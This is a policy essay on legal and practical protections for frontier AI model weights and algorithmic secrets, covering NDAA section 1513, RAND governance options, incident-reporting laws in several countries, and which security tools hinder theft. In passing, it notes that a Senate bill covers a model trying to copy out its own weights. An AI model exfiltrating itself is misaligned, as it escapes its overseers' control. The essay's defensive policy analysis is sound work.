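Section 1513 requires security to be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if somebody stole the technology or tampered with it. Officials therefore have to consider what would happen if an adversary had a system, whereas the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure is about the harm if it stopped working. The framework must also address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Congress didn't list outages or recovery, but the Pentagon could add them because the framework must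 cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

The most capable systems take priority because they are likely to interest attackers most. The strictest requirements for these systems must give protection similar to that of "national security systems", the legal term for government computer systems used for purposes such as intelligence work and military command. The text doesn't mention RAND's security levels, but its "highly capable" attackers seem similar to those at the upper end of RAND's scale.

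The definitions leave large gaps. Section 1513 binds only companies that have a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in May 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It left out Anthropic, with which it was in dispute over limits on the military use of Claude. A developer with no such agreement has no duties under the section, even if a foreign government wants its weights.

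The section also covers only systems that the Pentagon has acquired. A company could supply one model to the military and keep a better one in testing, and the law would not require it to protect the better one. Some protection would probably carry over, since the methods behind the military's model count as its components and the company is likely to reuse many of them. More broadly, the law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that the Pentagon's requirements may become a de facto standard for the rest of the industry because it buys so much.

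That can only happen once the requirements exist. Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for a status update to its defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, notes that the date has passed. There is no public sign that the Pentagon delivered the update, but it may have done so privately, since the section does not require publication.

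There are other reasons to expect delay. The framework is supposed to extend existing schemes such as CMMC, but the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside audits in July, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the cost of slowing AI down, and the Pentagon's leaders have signaled that they favor speed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote a January memo by Secretary Pete Hegseth that includes the line "speed wins", and they expect Congress to have to press the Pentagon to take the security benefits seriously.

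Two bills would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, puts the theft or exfiltration of weights first in its list of covered incidents, and includes cases in which a model tries to copy out its own weights. In September, Gillibrand and Jim Banks introduced a second bill that would require large AI contractors to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery. According to Vincent, contractors would also have to tell the Pentagon who has access to the weights and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

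The second bill would reach slightly beyond the Pentagon's direct suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover a contractor only if it has or seeks at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts. The contractor must also have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that has. A firm that builds military software on another company's model could therefore have to report, but the duty would fall on that firm, not on the model's developer. Neither bill had become law by the autumn. Congress could still attach such provisions to the defence act for fiscal 2027, which Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe as unfinished on 1 December.

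### RAND's four options

Procurement is only one way to impose security on AI developers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared it with three others in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They examined seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They rated each option on how much security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how little it would burden industry.

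| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps burden on industry down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The option with the best security rating would need a new act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk general-purpose models would have to register their models, submit security plans and meet standards designed "to prevent theft, misuse, or compromise". The goals would include protection against nation-state attackers. The institute would inspect developers in person, run its own simulated break-ins and protect whistleblowers. It could punish companies that failed to comply and ultimately suspend their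 operations.

This option does not require declaring AI a critical infrastructure sector. A company would come under the rules because its models were dangerous, whether or not any essential service used them. An agency whose job is to keep operations going would also be poorly suited to hold the power to suspend them. Yet the option owes something to infrastructure protection, because nuclear power, chemicals and health care each are, or belong to, one of the sixteen designated sectors. An industry can therefore be designated and also have binding security rules.

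Authorisation for federal use would rely on the government's power as a customer. The General Services Administration, which handles much civilian procurement, would extend its existing approval scheme for cloud services to AI. A developer would need approval before agencies could use its models, and would have to pass periodic audits by an outside assessor to keep it. Mitch and colleagues rate this option only medium for security because companies can decline to take part, and some will if the requirements are too strict. Section 1513 has the same weakness. Its highest tier calls for very strong protection, and the developers facing the greatest cost may be those that can most easily find other customers.

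Under industry-led certification, companies would write the standards together and could lose their certificates for breaking them. The standards would suit real working conditions, but would probably be laxer to avoid scaring off members. Under self-regulation, each company would choose its own measures, while the government offered threat intelligence, simulated break-ins and personnel vetting.

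That last option is close to current policy for companies outside Pentagon procurement. Under a national security memorandum of June 2026, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies are to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. According to Mondaq, the help on offer includes threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, assistance with vetting, and better physical and cyber security for data centres. All of it would be useful against spies, but a company whose weights a foreign government wanted could turn it down. By Mitch and colleagues' ratings, the United States has so far chosen the weakest option for AI developers in general and something like the medium one for the Pentagon's suppliers.

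The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues say the choice of option should depend on how dangerous one thinks frontier AI will become and on whether market incentives alone would produce enough security. Someone who doubts that stolen weights could cause a catastrophe might reasonably prefer a low-cost option with a low security rating.

### Separating the service from the secret

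A more moderate position would use both kinds of law. Data centres and the services that let customers use models would count as critical infrastructure, while weights and algorithmic secrets would have separate rules, such as a version of section 1513 that applied to every frontier developer. The American Security Project already wants to designate only the largest data centres, which would fit the infrastructure half. Supporting both kinds of law is also politically possible, since Americans for Responsible Innovation, the leading advocate of designation, lists section 1513 among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

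The strongest reason for separate rules is that some models need protection only against outages, and others only against theft. A hospital might depend on a company that runs an open-weight model, so the service has to stay up, but there is nothing to keep secret because anyone can download the weights. If a developer uses a model only for internal research, its weights need to be kept secret, but no outside service depends on it. A single set of rules for both would either impose useless secrecy duties on the hospital's supplier or protect the research model mainly against outages.

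The U.S. Congress specified in Section 1513 that requirements should be tailored to the different tasks involved in developing, deploying, storing and hosting an AI system. A cloud company that only hosts a model would then have different duties from the developer that trained it, even if both had Pentagon contracts.

An obvious objection to separate rules is that the same company often runs the service and stores the secret weights on the same network. A data centre has to load the weights onto the machines that answer customers, and the same administrators keep those machines running and secure. Two regulators would therefore inspect the same servers, and each would need to know how the company guarded them. More officials would then know those details, and a spy could try to recruit any of them.

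A divided system would also struggle in the first hours after a break-in. The company would know that somebody was in its network, but might not know whether the intruder meant to copy the weights or shut the service down. If the theft regulator and the outage regulator each waited for evidence that the case was theirs, the intruder would gain time.

Congress could solve this part of the problem by requiring a single report that goes to both regulators and leaving them to work out who should respond. The senators who want the Pentagon to be told about stolen weights have not tried to separate theft from other attacks. The U.S. Senate bill from June also covers a compromised supply chain that could affect the "confidentiality, integrity, availability, reliability, or security" of a model, and the September bill would have contractors report incidents affecting availability as well as theft.

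Separate rules for secrecy and service are harder to apply when both cover the same servers. Many organisations answer to different officials for different things on one site. A hospital must follow one set of rules on emergency generators and another on the privacy of patients' records, but the generators don't need the records to run. A model service does need the weights, so restricting access to them may directly affect the service, and the aims of protecting the weights and keeping the service running can conflict.

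The split therefore works best where the service and the secret are physically separate. Regulators can apply secrecy rules to training clusters, research offices and unreleased models with little effect on customers, and they can strengthen a data centre's power supply and cooling without touching the weights. For the machines that serve customers, lawmakers would have to specify which set of rules prevails when the two conflict. Otherwise the company will decide, and it has an incentive to stay online because it loses revenue for every hour offline.

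## Whether the legal definitions of harm cover a theft that interrupts nothing

The case for separate secrecy rules rests on the assumption that infrastructure law barely covers a theft that leaves every service running. This is easy to check, because several governments have defined harm to critical infrastructure or specified which incidents its operators must report.

Suppose an intruder gets into an AI developer's network and copies a full set of model weights between 1 and 21 March, without damaging anything or doing anything customers notice. Two months later, on 21 May, the developer finds traces of the transfers and concludes that somebody has its weights. The company is American and has customers in Europe, Australia and the United Kingdom. It is often unclear whether a country's rules would apply to an AI developer, so assume for now that they all do.

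The texts that might apply include the 2001 American definition of critical infrastructure and CIRCIA, the American incident reporting law. The European Union has two directives from 2022. NIS2 deals with cybersecurity, and a 2024 regulation implementing it (2024/2690) sets out when certain digital businesses must report an incident. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive deals mainly with physical threats such as floods and sabotage. Australia has its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act of 2018. The British definition of critical national infrastructure is government policy, not statute.

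| Text | Deciding words, in summary | Does the theft count? | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US definition (2001) | Incapacity or destruction of the asset | No | None |
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Yes | Report to CISA within 72 hours, once the rule is in force |
| NIS2 and its 2024 regulation | Exfiltration of trade secrets | Yes | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72, final report a month later |
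| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Significant disruption of an essential service | No | None |
| Australian Act | "Relevant impact", including on the confidentiality of data | Yes | Report within 72 hours |
| UK definition | Loss or compromise with a significant impact on national security | Yes | None from the definition itself |

### CIRCIA's test for a reportable incident

CIRCIA matters most here, because American supporters of designation want to bring AI developers under it. Congress left CISA to work out which incidents companies must report. The agency's proposed rule, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), does this in two steps. A cyber incident is an event that actually jeopardises, without lawful authority, a computer system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. The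 incident is "substantial", and a company must report it, if it leads to any one of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods or services;
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised supplier, cloud company or other outside host.

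The hypothetical theft meets the first condition. CISA reads the "or" in the statute as deliberate, so a loss of confidentiality can qualify without an outage. Whether the loss is substantial depends on factors such as the type and volume of data and how long the breach lasted. The agency expects that any "meaningful exfiltration of data" will usually qualify. Its list of incidents that companies would probably have to report includes the deliberate exfiltration of sensitive data, for instance by downloading it to a flash drive. Copying terabytes of a developer's most valuable data over three weeks would clearly qualify. The duty to report would apply whether an employee or a foreign hacker copied the weights, because the test doesn't depend on the cause.

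CISA would normally treat persistent access by an outsider as a substantial loss of confidentiality in itself, so three weeks inside the network would probably be enough, even without proof that the weights had left. The developer must report once it has a "reasonable belief" that a reportable incident has occurred, even if it hasn't confirmed the cause. This helps in a case like the hypothetical one, where the evidence is two months old and may be incomplete.

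Once CISA's rule covers a company, the company must report substantial incidents anywhere in its network. Some companies asked CISA to require reports only about critical systems, but it decided against this, partly so that companies would not have to work out in advance which of their systems were critical. A theft from a research cluster would therefore count in the same way as a theft from the machines that serve customers. So would the theft of an unreleased model, which is an awkward case under the 2001 definition.

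The test would be even easier to meet if the intruder had come in through the developer's cloud provider. The fourth result does not require the loss to be substantial, and CISA takes this omission as a sign of how seriously Congress regarded such attacks. CISA's examples include access through a tampered software update "even if no known data exfiltration has been identified". The developer would have to report, but the cloud provider would have to do so only if the rule also covered it and it had itself suffered one of the four results.

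Some of the proposal's limits matter more to AI developers than to most companies. It covers only harm that has already happened. If a firewall stopped an intruder before any of the four results occurred, the developer would not have to report the attempt, although other developers might want to know that someone was trying to steal model weights.

Distillation probably falls outside the test as well. A customer who trains a new model on millions of answers may be breaking the developer's terms of service, but has received only what the service gives every customer. It would be hard to call that a loss of confidentiality, though the case would be different if the customer had used stolen credentials.

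The legal definitions partly cover algorithmic secrets. A stolen document that describes a new training method is information on a computer system, so the theft could be reportable. But a researcher who explains the same method to a competitor from memory has not touched a system, so there is no cyber incident to report.

### The status of the final rule

CISA's reporting rule under CIRCIA is not yet in force. CISA missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and then a target of May 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). It missed another in September and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October (Mondaq, 2026). The rule was still under review and unpublished on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026), and it is expected to take effect in early 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). Until then, private companies report to CISA voluntarily,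 so if the hypothetical theft had taken place in March 2026, the developer would have had no duty under CIRCIA to tell anyone.

The government also has not made public what it changed. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), said it was unclear how far CISA had revised the proposal in response to comments. CISA has acknowledged that many commenters wanted lighter burdens and clearer definitions. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). These remarks don't suggest that CISA has dropped data theft from the rule, but they don't rule it out.

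Congress put loss of confidentiality on the list of results that can make an incident reportable, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* considers CISA unlikely to depart from the parameters Congress set. But CISA reads that list as a minimum threshold, which it may raise but not lower. It could, for example, set a minimum size for reportable thefts. The complete weights of a frontier model would meet almost any threshold that still covered theft.

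Other American reporting duties already apply, but they fit the case less well. According to Mondaq, cleared defence contractors must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours. The contract clause behind that duty is meant to protect the Pentagon's sensitive information, which may not include a company's own weights. Listed companies must report an incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that it is material. That rule serves investors and does not cover developers without listed shares.

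### Trade secrets in European law

NIS2's definition of an incident includes breaches of confidentiality, but companies have to report only "significant" incidents, which are those that cause or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. A developer might argue that a theft it had overlooked for two months was not significant because it had cost the company nothing so far. Others could reply that a stolen model could cause great damage later, so the duty to report such a theft is open to dispute.

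The 2024 regulation is much clearer on this question. For the businesses it covers, which include cloud providers, data centres and companies that manage other firms' computer systems, an incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. The incident does not have to interrupt a service or involve a minimum volume of data. Of the six texts, this one comes closest to describing the theft of model weights, although it was written for digital businesses in general.

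EU law defines a trade secret as secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Closely guarded weights easily meet this definition, and an unpublished training method would too. The European test therefore suits algorithmic secrets better than the American one, provided that the leak went through the company's systems. However, a developer that had taken no reasonable steps to protect its weights might not hold a trade secret, and so might escape this part of the test. It could still have to report on another ground, such as direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5 percent of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

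The phrase "capable of causing" also covers some near misses. If the developer had found the intruder on 1 March, with access to the weights but before copying them, it would probably have had to report the incident in Europe. It might not have had to report it under CIRCIA if the intruder had only just got in.

In the hypothetical case, the developer would owe an early warning by 22 May, a fuller notification by 24 May and a final report about a month after that. These deadlines apply only if the regulation covers the developer, which is doubtful. The regulation's list does not name AI developers. A company that sells access to its models over the internet might count as a cloud provider, but one that only trained models and used them internally would have a good argument that it did not. The company hosting the weights might be covered instead. However, the trade secrets test refers to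 the reporting company's own secrets, so the host would have to report the loss of a customer's weights on some other ground.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive, by contrast, does not cover the copying of weights when it interrupts nothing. Its reporting duty applies to incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service or could do so. Authorities judge the disruption by the number of users affected, how long it lasts and how large an area it covers, and all three are zero for a silent theft. The developer might have to report the intruder's presence if the intruder could have shut the service down, but the copying itself would not trigger the duty. This gap matters less because the EU leaves cybersecurity to NIS2 and exempts digital infrastructure from the resilience directive's reporting duty. Failing the directive's test would therefore make no difference to a European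 developer that met the NIS2 test.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

The Australian Act uses the term "relevant impact" for harm to an infrastructure asset. An attack has such an impact if it affects the asset's availability, integrity or reliability, or the confidentiality of information about the asset or data stored in it. Model weights are data stored in the developer's systems, so stealing them has a relevant impact.

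The Australian parliament treated attacks that disrupt availability as more urgent than other attacks. An operator must report an attack that significantly affects the availability of its asset within 12 hours of becoming aware of it, but has 72 hours to report any other attack with a relevant impact. The extra two and a half days would matter if the developer caught the intruder during the copying, because a three-week transfer at a steady rate moves about a seventh of the file in three days. They would hardly matter for a theft that had gone unnoticed for two months.

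The British definition covers infrastructure whose "loss or compromise" would have a major effect on essential services, or a significant impact on national security, national defence or the functioning of the state. A stolen model has been compromised even if its owner can still use it, and the second part of the definition doesn't require any disruption to services. An official could therefore treat the weights of a dangerous model as critical national infrastructure because of what a thief might do with them. The American definition also covers harm to national security, but only harm caused by incapacity or destruction.

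However, the broader definition does not oblige the developer to do anything. British reporting duties come from other laws, mainly the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018. These originally required operators of essential services to report incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of the service. The hypothetical theft would not have been reportable under that wording. Ministers introduced a bill in November 2025 to widen the regulations.

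### Choosing firms and triggering duties

The laws differ less than they appear to in the table, because some of the definitions determine which companies or assets a government will treat as critical, while others determine what those companies must report. A government can designate a company as critical because an outage there would be harmful, and then require it to report a loss of secrecy.

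CISA proposes to cover hospitals with 100 or more beds, presumably because patients need them to stay open. A hospital would have to report a large enough theft of patient records even if the hacker only copied them and left every machine working.

Under the EU's resilience directive, national authorities identify critical entities by asking how badly an incident would disrupt essential services. Any company they identify automatically becomes an "essential entity" under NIS2 and must report significant breaches of confidentiality.

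In the United States, coverage depends less directly on the effects of an outage. Congress limited CIRCIA to companies in critical infrastructure sectors, and the outage test underlies the choice of those sectors. But it also told CISA to consider the consequences of both disruption and "compromise" when deciding which companies to cover, so secrecy has some bearing on coverage. CISA proposed to cover any company in the sixteen sectors that is too large to count as a small business in its industry, without examining what an outage at each company would do. Smaller companies would also be covered if they met certain criteria, such as knowingly supplying information technology to the federal government.

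Several frontier developers would probably qualify, since they are large and sell their models to federal agencies, but they can't be sure. According to Mondaq, CISA's account of who belongs to each sector relies on earlier plans, many from 2015, that were not written to define the sectors for regulation. Companies and members of Congress have also complained that the proposal covers too many firms, and CISA may have narrowed it.

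Designating AI as critical infrastructure would remove most of this doubt. If a President did so because of the harm an outage could do, and this brought developers under CIRCIA, they would also have to report stolen weights without any special provision on theft, assuming the final rule keeps the proposed test. Supporters of designation rarely mention this effect.

### How much of the mismatch argument survives

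The mismatch argument's first claim, that infrastructure law protects a function, largely holds for how governments choose what to protect but not for what they require companies to report. American, European and Australian reporting rules all cover breaches of confidentiality, so a theft that interrupts nothing can still trigger a legal duty. An agency could keep every service running while the secret was lost, but under these rules it should at least hear about the loss.

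A company that kept quiet would also be taking a risk, because CISA could subpoena information from it and refer it to the Justice Department. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a federal contractor could be suspended or banned from government work.

The rest of the argument is stronger. An agency can require reports of theft without making the protection of secrets its purpose, and CISA's reasons for its proposal mostly concern other potential victims. It wants to learn which techniques attackers are using and to warn companies that attackers have not yet reached. It describes unauthorised access as harmful partly because it gives an adversary a "launching off point" to go deeper into a network. Of its ten examples of incidents that would probably be reportable, the first seven are about interrupted, blocked or unsafe operations, and only the last is mainly about stealing data.

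The reporting procedure also fits an outage better than a theft. After the first report, the proposed rule requires a company to send updates about important new information until it tells CISA that the incident has ended and is "fully mitigated and resolved". A power company can say this once it has restored power and removed the intruder. An AI developer can remove the intruder and fix the security flaw, but it would find it hard to call the incident fully resolved while somebody else had the weights.

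A report would also come too late to stop the theft, though it might help protect another developer. Under the proposed American rule, the hypothetical developer would have until 24 May to tell CISA, 84 days after the intruder began copying and 64 days after the copying ended. A shorter deadline would make little difference, because the developer took two months to notice the theft, which accounts for nearly all of the 64 days.

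The duty to report also gives a company little reason to look harder for thefts. A developer that never discovers a theft breaks no reporting rule, while a rival with better monitoring will find more incidents and have to disclose them. NIS2 partly addresses this by separately requiring companies to take security measures, but CIRCIA has no equivalent. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security firm CyberSheath, told Infosecurity Magazine that CIRCIA contains no audit requirement as such and is "more of a government information-sharing mandate".

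Even a developer that discovers the theft may not be able to tell the government much. The proposal would require companies to keep records related to a reported incident for two years, but their systems may have deleted some of those records already. Zack Finstad of the technology firm Logically told the magazine that some systems keep only 30 days of information, which he expects will have to change. If the developer kept its network logs for 30 days, on 21 May they would go back only to 21 April, a month after the intruder finished copying.

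## Which infrastructure protection tools would hinder a thief

Under the reporting laws, an agency would learn that someone had copied a developer's weights, but usually only after the theft was complete. To prevent or interrupt a theft, the agency would have to use the tools it already offers to power companies and hospitals. Only some of these would hinder a thief.

A thief can reach a developer's secrets by four main routes. An outsider can break into the network. An insider, such as a researcher or an administrator, can take anything their job gives them access to. A spy can work through a supplier or a building, for example by tampering with a software update or planting a microphone. A customer can learn a lot through ordinary access to the model, mainly by distillation.

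In its 2024 study of AI model weights, RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories. The analysts included a method only if they found evidence that attackers had used it or if several experts vouched for it. Fifteen of the 38 are digital break-ins, such as exploiting unpatched software or guessing passwords. The other 23 include bribery, blackmail, wiretaps, planted job applicants, tampered equipment and armed raids.

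Backups, spare sites and recovery plans would block none of the 38 theft methods, because these methods work by reaching the weights and don't depend on the service going down. A careless backup could even help the thief, since one method is to look for less secure copies. Any protection against theft would have to come from other infrastructure protection tools.

The public record offers few cases against which to test these tools. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. The sources it cites concern a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. RAND did not attribute either leak to a foreign government. This short list is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that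 the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking, how they work and what traces they leave. Mitch and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Tactical intelligence, such as the internet addresses an intruder is using, lets security staff block an attack at once. Operational intelligence describes a whole campaign and its methods. Strategic intelligence covers larger questions, such as whether a foreign government is trying to obtain frontier models, and helps executives decide how much to spend on security.

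Mitch and colleagues give an example of how the exchange could work. An intelligence agency learns that someone is sending deceptive emails to AI developers, and writes a warning that leaves out its secret sources. A lead agency passes the warning to the developers' security teams, who search their networks and report back even if they find nothing. The lead agency then removes the companies' names, shares the results with the intelligence agencies, and gives more detail to any developer that found traces of the attack.

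Such warnings would help most against outside intrusion. They could also help with suppliers, because a developer that found a tampered product could warn the others. The same is true of customers who open accounts at several companies to extract what they can. Warnings would do little about an insider unless an intelligence agency knew that a particular employee was working for a foreign service and was willing to tell the developer.

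Industry interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that the number of agencies involved caused confusion. One said officials supplied too much tactical data, which companies could often obtain themselves, and too few assessments that executives could use. In a 2019 survey that the study cites, no more than 18 percent of respondents named a government programme as their main source of threat intelligence. Sending companies more intelligence can do harm if their security teams have so much to read that they miss an important warning.

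### Vulnerability scanning

A scanner checks a company's machines for known weaknesses, such as an outdated program or a database that anyone on the internet can open. CISA publishes a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, so companies can fix those first. According to CyberScoop, designated companies can also get access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a federal programme for monitoring networks.

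On a generous count, scanning is relevant to about six of RAND's 38 attack methods. Two exploit known flaws in ordinary software, and the others rely on flaws in machine-learning software, exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a less secure way of logging in.

But scanning can't find a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. RAND pointed out that states develop ways to exploit such flaws in advance and use them repeatedly, so each further attack costs them much less than it would a newcomer. Scanning also won't reveal a well-hidden back door in a supplier's product, and it doesn't stop an employee who is allowed to read the files or a customer who is allowed to query the model.

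### Incident response and reporting

Incident responders isolate the affected machines, work out how the intruder got in, and look for other footholds. A developer would also want them to interrupt any copying of the weights, which is easier because such large files take time to transfer. If responders cut the connection early, the thief would have only a fraction of the weights, which would probably be useless without the rest. Cutting the connection may not protect algorithmic secrets, because the first document a thief copies could contain the whole idea.

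Incident responders can help only after somebody notices the theft and calls them. RAND found that most of the advanced groups that establish themselves in networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them. Responders can also do less when the theft happens through an employee or a supplier. They can establish what a dishonest employee took, but often only after the employee has left with it. If the intruder is inside a supplier's network, the developer's responders may have no right to enter it.

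Incident reporting mainly helps the next victim. If one developer reports a tampered software update, every other customer of that supplier can check for it. A report about an insider is less useful to other companies, because they employ different people. The reporting duty probably doesn't cover distillation.

### Guards and buildings

Seven of the attack methods RAND lists require physical access to equipment, from planting a small device to a military takeover. Guards, locks, cameras and visitor checks address most of these, and the government has long experience of using them to protect power stations and ports. However, an administrator with a valid pass can still get in, and guards may not recognise a threat. For example, RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

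A developer protecting model weights must keep people and vehicles away from the machinery, as a substation operator does, and must also keep signals from leaving the building. Besides shielded rooms, the stricter levels in the later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include soundproofing and devices that make noise at the windows against eavesdroppers. Some of the experts consulted for the study who had a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against foreign states. The intelligence veterans may have seen attacks that the others had not, but a developer has no easy way to check.

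### Continuity planning and exercises

A continuity plan sets out which functions matter most, how long each can be down and what will replace it. Such a plan blocks none of the four routes, but the exercises that go with it could be useful. CISA has run tabletop exercises with AI companies, in which participants talk through an imaginary cyber incident and decide what they would do. It has also published a playbook on how the companies should share information.

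An emergency exercise could simulate the theft of terabytes of model weights from a data centre as easily as a power cut. Managers would have to decide, before any real theft, who may disconnect a model that customers are using and whom to call at night. Those decisions could save hours if an intruder or insider did steal the weights. This benefit depends on the organisers choosing theft as the scenario.

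### Binding standards

Under the binding standards that Mitch and colleagues outline, a company would pay a fine of $100,000 to $500,000 for reporting an incident late. Fines for systemic security failures would start at $10 million and grow each day until the company fixed the problem. They suggest capping total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent.

How much standards hinder a thief depends on what they require. A rule limiting who can read the weights, for instance, would make theft harder for both insiders and intruders. Of these tools, only standards could seriously address all four routes, since a regulator can require a company to vet staff, check suppliers and look for suspicious patterns in customers' queries.

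Existing standards would leave gaps, however. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 security measures for model weights with five existing sets of standards and guidance, including CISA's goals for infrastructure companies. Several measures had no detailed standard in any of the five sets. These included monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights, setting decoys for intruders, and testing defenses with software that repeatedly tries to steal the weights. A regulator who only made the existing documents compulsory would therefore omit some of the measures most specific to theft.

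Another gap concerns limits on how fast data can leave the system. If engineers allowed only one gigabyte a day through a connection, a thief using it would need more than eight years to remove three terabytes. Mitch and colleagues say such limits need trials before anyone can agree on good practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would normally write the standards, works slowly compared with the AI industry. It has begun a project to produce early drafts faster, but this risks setting the rules before anyone knows what works.

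The table rates each tool by what it could plausibly do for a developer that used it well.

| Tool | Outside intrusion | Insider | Supplier or building | Ordinary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Useful if specific and prompt | Little, unless it identifies a spy | Some, by exposing tampered products | Some, by exposing abusive accounts |
| Vulnerability scanning | Good against known flaws | Almost none | Some, for known flaws in supplied software | None |
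| Incident response | Good if someone notices in time | Some, mostly afterwards | Limited outside the developer's own network | Little |
| Incident reporting | Helps the next target | Little | Helps the supplier's other customers | Probably no duty to report |
| Site protection | None against remote attack | Limited against staff with passes | Good against break-ins, weak against bugs | None |
| Continuity plans and exercises | Only exercises help | Only exercises help | Only exercises help | None |
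| Binding standards | Potentially strong | Potentially strong | Potentially strong | Some |

Even tools with a good rating may not stop the most capable thieves. RAND noted that, according to American intelligence assessments, several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt many kinds of US infrastructure. It concluded that the requirements and resources available to the designated sectors are not enough to keep foreign states out consistently. The same tools should work better against ordinary criminals, since RAND's experts thought that only states or attackers of similar strength could carry out eight of the 38 attack methods.

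### Why methods are harder to contain than weights

All of these tools work better for weights than for algorithmic secrets. A developer can ban its weights from laptops, which rules out many attacks that begin with an employee's device, but researchers need access to those secrets every day.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took most of their 44 attack vectors from the earlier list for weights and added six that matter especially for ideas. For instance, spies can read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw an employee into indiscreet conversation, or approach former employees. Experts at the study's workshop said some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Scanning the company's systems afterwards would not reveal such a leak, and responders could not stop it by cutting a connection.

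A company's own AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant with access to all of the company's code might reveal one team's method to an employee on another team who doesn't have permission to see it.

Insiders are the obvious worry. In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, with stealing trade secrets. Guards and vulnerability scans do little to stop employees, who already have passwords and passes. To catch an insider, a company has to notice unusual use of files that the person is allowed to open.

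Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is to divide up the knowledge. At their second level, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the company sets formal boundaries between subjects and records who is allowed access to each. By the fourth, encryption separates the subjects, so a spy hired by the company learns about only one of them. At that level, the company also makes staff take holidays, during which a stand-in may spot something suspicious, and plants false information to trace leaks. Infrastructure agencies have had little reason to teach water companies any of these measures.

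A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply a stolen method. A thief without them could still sell the method to someone who has them.

### Vetting, counterintelligence and practice break-ins

The government can vet people more thoroughly than a company can, because it has access to criminal and intelligence records. People who work in American ports, for example, must pass government identity, criminal and terrorism checks. Chemical plants once had to check their staff against a terrorist watchlist, and Mitch and colleagues report that the scheme identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access. These checks are mainly meant to catch people who might attack the site, so a spy with a doctorate and no criminal record would probably pass.

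Mitch and colleagues describe three ways of extending vetting to AI developers:

- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which manages federal clearances, could investigate employees in sensitive jobs, grant them clearances and keep checking them afterwards. Only US citizens would qualify.
- The same agency could run selected checks, for example for ties to foreign intelligence, and leave the decision to the company. This might cover foreign nationals, but the agency would need new legal authority.
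- Companies could submit names to a lead agency, which would search security databases and answer only "pass" or "fail".

All three have drawbacks. The clearance agency has a backlog, outdated records can wrongly block good candidates, and AI companies depend heavily on researchers born abroad. Databases of terrorists and spies may also miss an employee who is careless or wants money.

Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, is harder still for a company to do alone. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government review how it ranks threats to AI developers among its intelligence priorities, since this ranking guides what American agencies collect. Agencies could then share details of the threats with developers' security-cleared employees in secure rooms, though newer developers may have few of either. The National Security Agency (NSA) already has a centre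 for AI security, but it offers intelligence and testing mainly to defence contractors.

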